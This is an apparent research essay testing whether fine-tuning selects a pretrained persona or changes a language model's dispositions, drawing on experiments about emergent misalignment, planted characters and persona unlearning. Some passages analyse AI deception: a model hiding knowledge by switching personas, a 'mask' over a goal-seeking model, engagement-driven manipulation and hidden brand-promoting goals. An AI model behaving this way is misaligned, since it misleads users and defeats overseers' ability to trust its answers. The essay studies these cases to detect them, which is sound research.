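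Their larger models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, another on the same reflections only at the end, and a third without them. The researchers tuned all three identically, then gave them moral dilemmas unlike anything in the constitution. The model trained on the reflections throughout chose the risky option less often than the one that got them late, by 19 percentage points, and less often than the one without them, by 18 points. In models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, these gaps were only about 4 and 2 points, so a null result in a small model may be weak evidence about a larger one.

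The order of the text mattered here, which it wouldn't if pretraining only recorded how common each persona was. The early reflections therefore probably changed how the model represents values more generally. Tice and colleagues found less need to add documents early. When they added their documents only in the last 1% of base training, the tuned model was misaligned 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they included them throughout.

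This experiment's strongest evidence for persona selection comes from tests in which the researchers removed every tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. They did this for each of five articles. The tuned models still cited the missing article at 21% of the usual rate on average, while models pretrained without reflections never cited it. So the Assistant had acquired a trait that appeared only in pretraining. But citing an article is a shallow trait, and the model might have learned to do it in any reflection on that topic, no matter who was writing.

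Most of the benefit on the moral dilemmas also disappeared when tuning used ordinary answers instead of answers in the persona's voice. Using the same assistant marker in pretraining and tuning made little difference, so the model had not just learned what to write after a marker. Both results fit persona selection, because ordinary answers are poor evidence for this particular persona. But answers in the persona's voice also teach its values directly, so the case for selection depends on whether they helped the model pretrained on the reflections more than the model pretrained without them, which they did.

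After further training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, all the models followed the constitution less well, but those that had seen reflections from the start still followed it better than the others. Minder's team concludes that tuning can't give a model values it didn't learn in pretraining. That goes beyond the evidence, since they tuned the models on 300,000 short conversations and didn't use preference training or reinforcement learning.

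### Facts about a named assistant

Much smaller experiments can test whether a model acts on what it has read about a character. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, trained the base version of GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answers in German. The training text contained no examples of the chatbots' answers. The researchers then had the model answer questions in English as each chatbot and counted how often it behaved as described.

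When a single description of each chatbot was repeated many times, the model succeeded at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. The researchers attribute that difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description, the model succeeded 17% of the time. Smaller models could learn to recite the descriptions just as well, but were worse at acting on them. An experimenter who plants a character should therefore check that the model can play it before tuning, because otherwise the character isn't available for tuning to select.

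In a follow-up with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the researchers rewarded Pangolin's film reviews for being positive and gave a much larger reward for writing in German, which the prompt never mentioned. The model that had been trained on text about Pangolin quickly found the larger reward and came to write in German 88% of the time. A model without that training never found it. Afterwards, the first model also tended to answer in German when the prompt named other chatbots. The text about Pangolin determined what the model learned, but reward training then spread the habit to other characters, which strict persona selection doesn't allow.

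More recently, researchers have done this with real assistants. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents saying that Gemini has certain traits, and then on conversations in which it shows them. Training on the conversations instilled the traits, and Gemini showed them even in unfamiliar situations. But the conversations demonstrate the same traits that the documents describe, so this result doesn't show that tuning selected a character the model had only read about.

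### Two characters with one trait in common

A commenter on the persona selection model proposed a cleaner test, in which the pretraining data describe two invented people. John likes the beach, football and Renaissance art, while Sam likes the beach, basketball and the art of the Dutch Golden Age. The experimenter varies how many documents describe each person, trains the model only to say that it likes the beach, and then asks which sport and art it likes.

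John and Sam would both say they like the beach, so this training doesn't favour either of them. Under strict persona selection, it should raise the weight of both and leave the ratio between them unchanged. If n_J and n_S are the numbers of documents about John and Sam, we might expect

log [P(football) / P(basketball)] = k · log (n_J / n_S)

where k measures how strongly a character's frequency affects his weight. With k = 1, the weights are proportional to the number of documents. If tuning creates a habit of praising the beach and nothing else, the choice of sport should stay where it was. Counting only answers that name one of the two sports, and assuming that the model has no preference between them otherwise, the probability of football would be:

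| Documents about John and Sam | Persona selection, k = 1 | Persona selection, k = 3 | Narrow habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 10% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 96% | 50% |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 99.9% | 50% |

A defender of persona selection could fit a wide range of results by choosing k after seeing them. The experimenter should therefore measure k before tuning, by having the model continue the words of a speaker who says he likes the beach. Strict persona selection predicts the same curve before and after tuning. If the curve is steeper after tuning, training has favoured the more common character beyond what the evidence supports.

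A rising curve could also come from a change of disposition. If John's documents always mention the beach and football together, the model may link the two words, so training on one would make the other more likely for any speaker. To prevent this, each document could mention only one of John's tastes, so that only his name connects them. Berglund and colleagues found that older models succeeded at most 9% of the time when they had to combine facts from separate documents in this way. The experimenter should also add documents about a third character, who hates sport, and ask the tuned model to play her. If she now praises football, training has changed more than the weights the model gives to John and Sam.

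The commenter also asked what would happen if the model read about John first and Sam later. Bayes' rule gives the same weights in either order, but timing mattered a lot for the synthetic persona, so the experimenter should mix the documents randomly or run both orders.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading runs. They trained some models on text about clerks who follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, and others on text about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. All the models were then tuned on 8,192 assignments in which both kinds of clerk would choose the same crew. When the two rules later conflicted, a GLM-4.5-Air model trained on the charter text followed the charter 90% of the time, and one trained on the cheapest-crew text chose the cheapest crew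 92% of the time. The same tuning therefore brought out whichever motive the earlier text had given the clerks.

But when 164 of the tuning examples (2%) favoured the opposite motive, these rates fell to 13% and 46%. The researchers see this as a sign that planted motives are fragile. We should also expect this drop if the model is inferring who the speaker is, because only those 164 examples distinguish the two clerks. If a profit-seeker chooses the cheaper crew 95% of the time in a conflict and a charter-follower 5% of the time, each such choice multiplies the odds that the clerk is a profit-seeker by 19, and five multiply them by about 2.5 million.

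The retrained model's statements about itself are harder to reconcile with persona selection. It now mostly chose the cheapest crew, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. A profit-seeking clerk would have no obvious reason to endorse the charter unless he were also hypocritical. A simpler explanation is that the model learned a habit limited to assigning crews.

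Baines's team also tested whether a character's remaining traits follow from the ones in the tuning data. They tuned models on correct assignments that involved only five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on documents about the whole charter beforehand raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gains were smaller when the documents described those clauses without showing anyone following them. In a similar experiment with an invented programming language, the models followed the rules missing from the tuning data less often as tuning went on. So traits planted by the documents sometimes appear without being in the tuning data, but much less reliably than if tuning simply selected a complete character. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition.

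### Making a persona hard to elicit

The reverse experiment removes a character. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, try to change a model's weights so that prompts can no longer bring out a chosen persona. If s(x, y) scores from 0 to 1 how strongly reply y to question x expresses the persona, they count the persona as inaccessible when

E[s(x, y)] ≤ ε

for every prompt that requests the persona and every question that gives it a chance to appear, where ε is a small tolerance. In practice, they test 50 new questions with five newly worded prompts. The model may still know about the persona and describe it.

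Training a model not to repeat particular answers isn't enough to remove a persona. With one standard method, an impolite Llama-3.1-8B reproduced much less of its earlier answers, but its score for forgetting the persona rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100. Another method scored 73.7, but the quality of the model's answers fell to 1.1 out of 100, so the method had mostly broken the model. The researchers' own method computes a persona vector from polite and impolite answers to the same questions, then trains the model away from the impolite side of the vector and towards the polite answer. They report that this suppresses all five personas they tried, including an evil one, but moderately reduces the model's general ability.

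An experimenter could edit a model to make the evil persona, say, a thousand times less probable on every prompt, then train the edited and unedited models on bad medical advice and measure their misalignment on unrelated questions throughout training. If that persona causes the misalignment and training only changes its prior, the log-odds of a misaligned answer should be about 6.9 (the natural log of 1,000) lower in the edited model at every checkpoint, so misalignment would appear later. If training instead creates the harmful behaviour without using the persona, both models should become misaligned at about the same time.

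The edit might also suppress harmful answers in general, so the experimenter should compare the edited model with one from which the same method has removed an apathetic persona. Another villain could also replace the removed one, so the test should cover several bad characters. Tice and colleagues instead added text about well-behaved AIs to the pretraining data, and this did not protect their models against emergent misalignment. Their result is only weak evidence against persona selection, because the data still contained many human villains and thousands of bad examples could outweigh even a strong prior for a good assistant.

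## Whether the distinction is coherent

All of these tests assume that selecting a persona differs from changing a disposition. The four main arguments against this assumption are each partly right.

### A new default is a new disposition

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. Glass is fragile because it tends to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. By this definition, if a model used to answer vague questions in many voices and now answers them as the Assistant, its dispositions have changed, even if all its personas are intact. Persona selection would then be one kind of disposition change. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) defines personas themselves as stable profiles of dispositions that we can recognise again and interpret as characters.

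The best reply is to accept this and distinguish the default from what underlies it. Suppose a woman who speaks French and English moves from Paris to London and starts greeting strangers in English. Another woman makes the same move and forgets her French. Both now tend to say "hello", but only the first can still answer a French speaker in French.

Two tuned models might both answer a vague request as the Assistant but respond differently to a page from a ship's log. One might write the pirate as the base model did, while the other writes a more polite pirate. The two hypotheses make different predictions about the pirate, regardless of what we call the change in the default persona. The default persona matters more to most users, though, because they never give the model a prompt like this.

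### Prompts that act like weight changes

The second argument is that a prompt and a change to the weights can be interchangeable. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied how models learn from examples in a prompt. In the simplest version of their result, an attention step gathers information from earlier tokens, and the next step multiplies its output by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output for some token without a given piece of context, and a + d the output with it. Now change the weights by

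ΔW = (W d) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², the new weights give

(W + ΔW) a = W a + W d = W (a + d)

For this token, changing the weights has exactly the same effect as adding the context. The change has rank 1, like the smallest adapter researchers used to induce misalignment. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to more positions in the text and to later layers. If describing a sailor in the prompt is equivalent to changing the weights, it seems arbitrary to say that the prompt selects a persona and training changes the model.

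However, the equivalent weight change differs from token to token. Suppose W is a single number, 1. If the context raises the attention output for one token from 1 to 2, doubling W has the same effect. If it raises the output for another token from 2 to 3, W has to be 1.5. Dherin and colleagues accept that, in general, no single fixed change represents a context exactly. They found fixed changes that were good approximations, but in a one-layer model trained on linear regression, a task very different from playing a sailor.

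The algebra also holds for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. A random network can't imitate anyone, so the equivalence can't show that changing weights selects a persona. It also doesn't show that every weight change has an equivalent prompt. For example, a short prompt probably couldn't reproduce the effect of setting a thousand randomly chosen weights to zero.

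Strict persona selection could hold or fail for a prompt or for a change to the weights. Either one could make the sailor more probable, and either could teach the model a list of invented product codes. In both cases, we can ask whether the sailor still talks as he did before once it is clear that he is speaking.

### Refinement without a limit

Marks and colleagues say that tuning refines the Assistant persona. If refinement has no limit, any change counts as selection. Similarly, any tuned model counts as a conditioned base model if anything can count as evidence. Suppose each of 80 training updates makes the sailor one percentage point more likely to thank whoever he is talking to. No single update creates a new character, but together they raise the rate from 2% to 82%.

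A commenter on their post predicted that intensive reinforcement learning would gradually distort the Assistant, for example by changing what counts as honest. Marks asked whether the result would be something that descended from the Assistant but looked less and less like any persona in the pretraining text. He compared it to the forelimbs of mammals, which have a common origin but very different forms. Strict persona selection requires resemblance, because if descent were enough to make it the same persona, tuning could change everything about the Assistant and still count as refinement.

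An experimenter can set a limit on what counts as refining a persona before looking at the tuned model. They could describe a helpful assistant to the base model in 50 different ways, measure how much its answers vary between descriptions, and count the tuned Assistant as a refinement only if its answers fall within that range. The comparison always has to be with the base model, because comparing each checkpoint with the previous one would miss a large change made in small steps.

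Beckmann and Butlin suggest that there may be natural boundaries between personas, because a model's activations tend to settle into a few separate regions, or *basins*, each corresponding to a persona. A change within a basin would then refine a persona, and a new basin would be a new persona. As evidence that personas have a simple structure, they cite Lu and colleagues' analysis of 275 characters in three tuned models, in which 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variation between the characters.

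Finding that points lie mostly along a few directions doesn't show that there are separate basins, because a smooth cloud of points can also have that shape. Beckmann and Butlin also cite the similarity between the misalignment directions that different datasets produce, but in Drake and Eberstadt's models that similarity mostly disappeared after whitening. An experimenter who sets a limit in advance doesn't need natural boundaries, although the limit will be somewhat arbitrary.

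### What the persona selection model permits

Marks and colleagues accept that a tuned model can learn new skills, have a distribution over several Assistant personas, or drop the character altogether. For example, some models asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times eventually produce text that resembles their pretraining data.

They also allow for the model playing the Assistant badly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues guess that the model was trying to combine two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, as someone who knows arithmetic and as someone who says no to questions like this.

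To show what would count against the theory, they imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better, but in both cases the author is trying to write the character. The line would count against the theory only if it had some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message in the numbers.

By the same reasoning, the persona theory can explain incompetent behaviour much more easily than competent behaviour that serves no character's purposes. Suppose a tuned model's recipes, legal letters and sea stories all promote one brand of salt, each in the way most likely to persuade its reader. If the characters writing them have no reason to care about salt, the promotion is hard to explain as the model playing those characters badly.

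A defender could still propose a hidden salesman behind all of them. Strange goals don't rule out a persona either. As a commenter pointed out, an AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips is a familiar character in science fiction. The salt example would therefore count against the theory only if the base model couldn't play such a salesman.

Even then, it might not refute the theory, because Marks and colleagues claim only that the Assistant persona is a key determinant of behaviour. Their questions for future work include what exactly a persona is and which kinds of learning the theory excludes.

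### From a mask to an operating system

Marks and colleagues also leave open whether anything besides the Assistant pursues goals. They describe a range of views:

| View | What pursues goals | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Alien behind a mask | The model itself, which plays the Assistant for its own ends | No |
| Router | The personas and, in a limited way, a simple mechanism that switches between them | Not always |
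| Actor | Another persona, who plays the Assistant | Only if the actor plays the part faithfully |
| Author or story | An implied author, or in a loose sense the plot | Not always |
| Operating system | Only the personas, which the model simulates | Yes, apart from simple additions such as a content filter |

An unfaithful actor is like someone who plays Hamlet and makes him call for higher pay for actors. In the story view, the Assistant could be a sincerely helpful character whom the plot later corrupts, without the character ever having planned it.

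A router, which switches the model between personas, is the most awkward case for the distinction between selection and disposition change. Suppose training rewards a model for keeping users engaged. It might learn to estimate how bored the user is and switch to a different persona when the estimate is too high. The system would then act as if it wanted the user's attention, even if none of its personas wanted it.

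Marks and colleagues give another example, in which a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could normally play Alice and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user gets a misleading answer although no persona has lied, because Bob doesn't know what happened.

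If the model switches to Bob, it has acquired a new disposition to switch between personas, even though this resembles selection in leaving both characters unchanged. A new prior isn't enough to produce the switch. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally probable before training, whatever the question. To give Alice odds of 99 to 1 on ordinary questions and 1 to 99 on questions about the Olympics, training has to raise her log-odds by 4.6 for the ordinary questions and lower them by 4.6 for the Olympics questions. Strict persona selection requires the same shift for both.

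One could distinguish a lying persona from a switch to another persona by asking, in one question, who won the 2022 World Cup and who won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. A lying Alice would answer the first part and claim not to know the second, whereas Bob would know neither answer, unless the model switched personas partway through. Another test, suggested by a commenter, is to train a probe to detect ordinary lies by the Assistant and check whether it also detects deception by persona switching.

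Marks and colleagues think the evidence so far does little to decide between these views. Tuned models usually show no consistent goals outside the chat format, which counts against the most extreme version of the mask view. But the coin-flip results are compatible with several views.

### One process at two levels

The fourth argument is that the hypotheses describe the same process at different levels. All ordinary tuning changes parameters, so "the parameters changed" and "a persona became more probable" can both be true, just as "the gas got hotter" and "its molecules sped up" can both be true of a heated gas.

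Some parameter changes don't amount to selecting a persona. Making the Assistant more probable and raising the probability of the word "scarecrow" for every speaker both change parameters, but the second also changes how other personas speak, including the sailor when he tells jokes.

Research on preferences suggests how to look for this difference inside a model. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues (2026), who found a direction in a model's activations that tracks its preference for a task. Activity along this direction is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email when the model answers as the ordinary Assistant, but high for phishing when it plays an evil persona.

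The personas therefore seem to share some of the machinery that represents preferences, and the active persona affects the result. If tuning only changes which persona is active, the evil persona should still like phishing as much as before. If tuning changes the shared machinery, the evil persona's preferences could change along with the Assistant's. An experimenter could tell these cases apart by having several personas consider the same tasks before and after tuning.

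### Which entity has the traits?

It is also unclear what has the dispositions that tuning is supposed to change. The model is the obvious candidate, but it takes part in millions of conversations and can behave very differently in each. A particular server isn't a better candidate, since a conversation can move between servers and each server handles many conversations at once.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation and its memory. He says it has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", terms that leave open whether it has a real mind. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts his comparison of this entity to an online shopping cart, which is one cart even though it runs on many machines.

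Beckmann and Butlin prefer the *virtual instance*, one model's activity in one conversation, because a thread can pass from one model to another. When Claude was asked to write a line to follow one about grabbing a carrot, it represented the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the new line. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive the text but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead.

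They also take seriously two views on which personas have minds of their own. On the *instance-persona* view, a new mind begins whenever the persona changes during a conversation. On the *model-persona* view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a given persona's behaviour, so the same mind can appear in many conversations.

In a preliminary experiment, Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation in which Qwen3-32B had come to describe itself as conscious. They edited the stored activations for its earlier replies to make them more like the Assistant's, without changing the text. They then asked the model who it was, ten times with each set of activations. It always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original activations and a language model with the edited ones. So the model seems to infer who is speaking partly from its earlier activations, as well as from the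 words. The main test used a single conversation, so it's unclear how general this is.

Other philosophers describe the character differently. The role-play account of Shanahan and colleagues can be read as implying that there is no individual with traits of its own, only a model and the parts it plays. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory could narrow the gap between role play and authenticity. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters emerge as the user and the model each try to predict the other. If so, tuning changes the model but not the user, who also helps produce the character.

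The meaning of the hypotheses depends on which entity has the dispositions. If the model has them, even a change of prior alters them. If the personas have them, in the model-persona sense, a change of prior leaves them unchanged, but making the sailor more polite alters them. If each conversation has its own dispositions, tuning can't change them, because no conversation exists both before and after tuning. Tuning can only change what later conversations are like. An experimenter can avoid much of this dispute by reporting exactly what they measured, such as how often the tuned model makes the sailor say thank you.

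### Measuring how much is selection

Instead of asking which hypothesis is true, we can ask how much of a change is reweighting, how much is alteration of existing personas and how much is new. The experimenter begins with a fixed list of personas and a limit on refinement, then calculates three average KL divergences from the tuned model:

- D₀ is the divergence of the original base model.
- D₁ is the divergence after choosing the best new prior over the listed personas.
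- D₂ is the divergence after also letting each persona change, up to the limit.

The share of the change due to reweighting is (D₀ − D₁)/D₀, the share due to altered personas is (D₁ − D₂)/D₀, and the remaining share, D₂/D₀, is new. Suppose the three divergences are 60, 18 and 6 nats per answer. Then 70% of the change is due to reweighting, 20% is due to altered personas and 10% is new. A rule for switching from Alice to Bob would count as new, even though both characters existed before tuning.

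If two models tuned by the same recipe also differ by about 6 nats, the last 10% may only be random variation between training runs. The calculation also favours persona selection, because it adjusts the prior first and so attributes to the prior any change that an altered persona could also explain. Repeating it with the personas changing first would show how much of the change is ambiguous.

The shares will probably differ between kinds of tuning. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to learn from scratch to solve hard chess puzzles. The shares may also differ between settings. For example, reweighting might account for 90% of the change in ordinary conversations but only 40% when the model writes a sailor's diary. A single average would hide the result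 that matters most for the strict hypothesis.

A change in dispositions can be important even if it accounts for only a small share of the divergence between the original and tuned models. If tuning adds a filter that stops every persona from giving instructions for making anthrax, the filter will contribute almost nothing to a divergence averaged over ordinary questions. The experimenter should therefore test dangerous requests separately and report how often the behaviour changed, as well as the divergence in nats.
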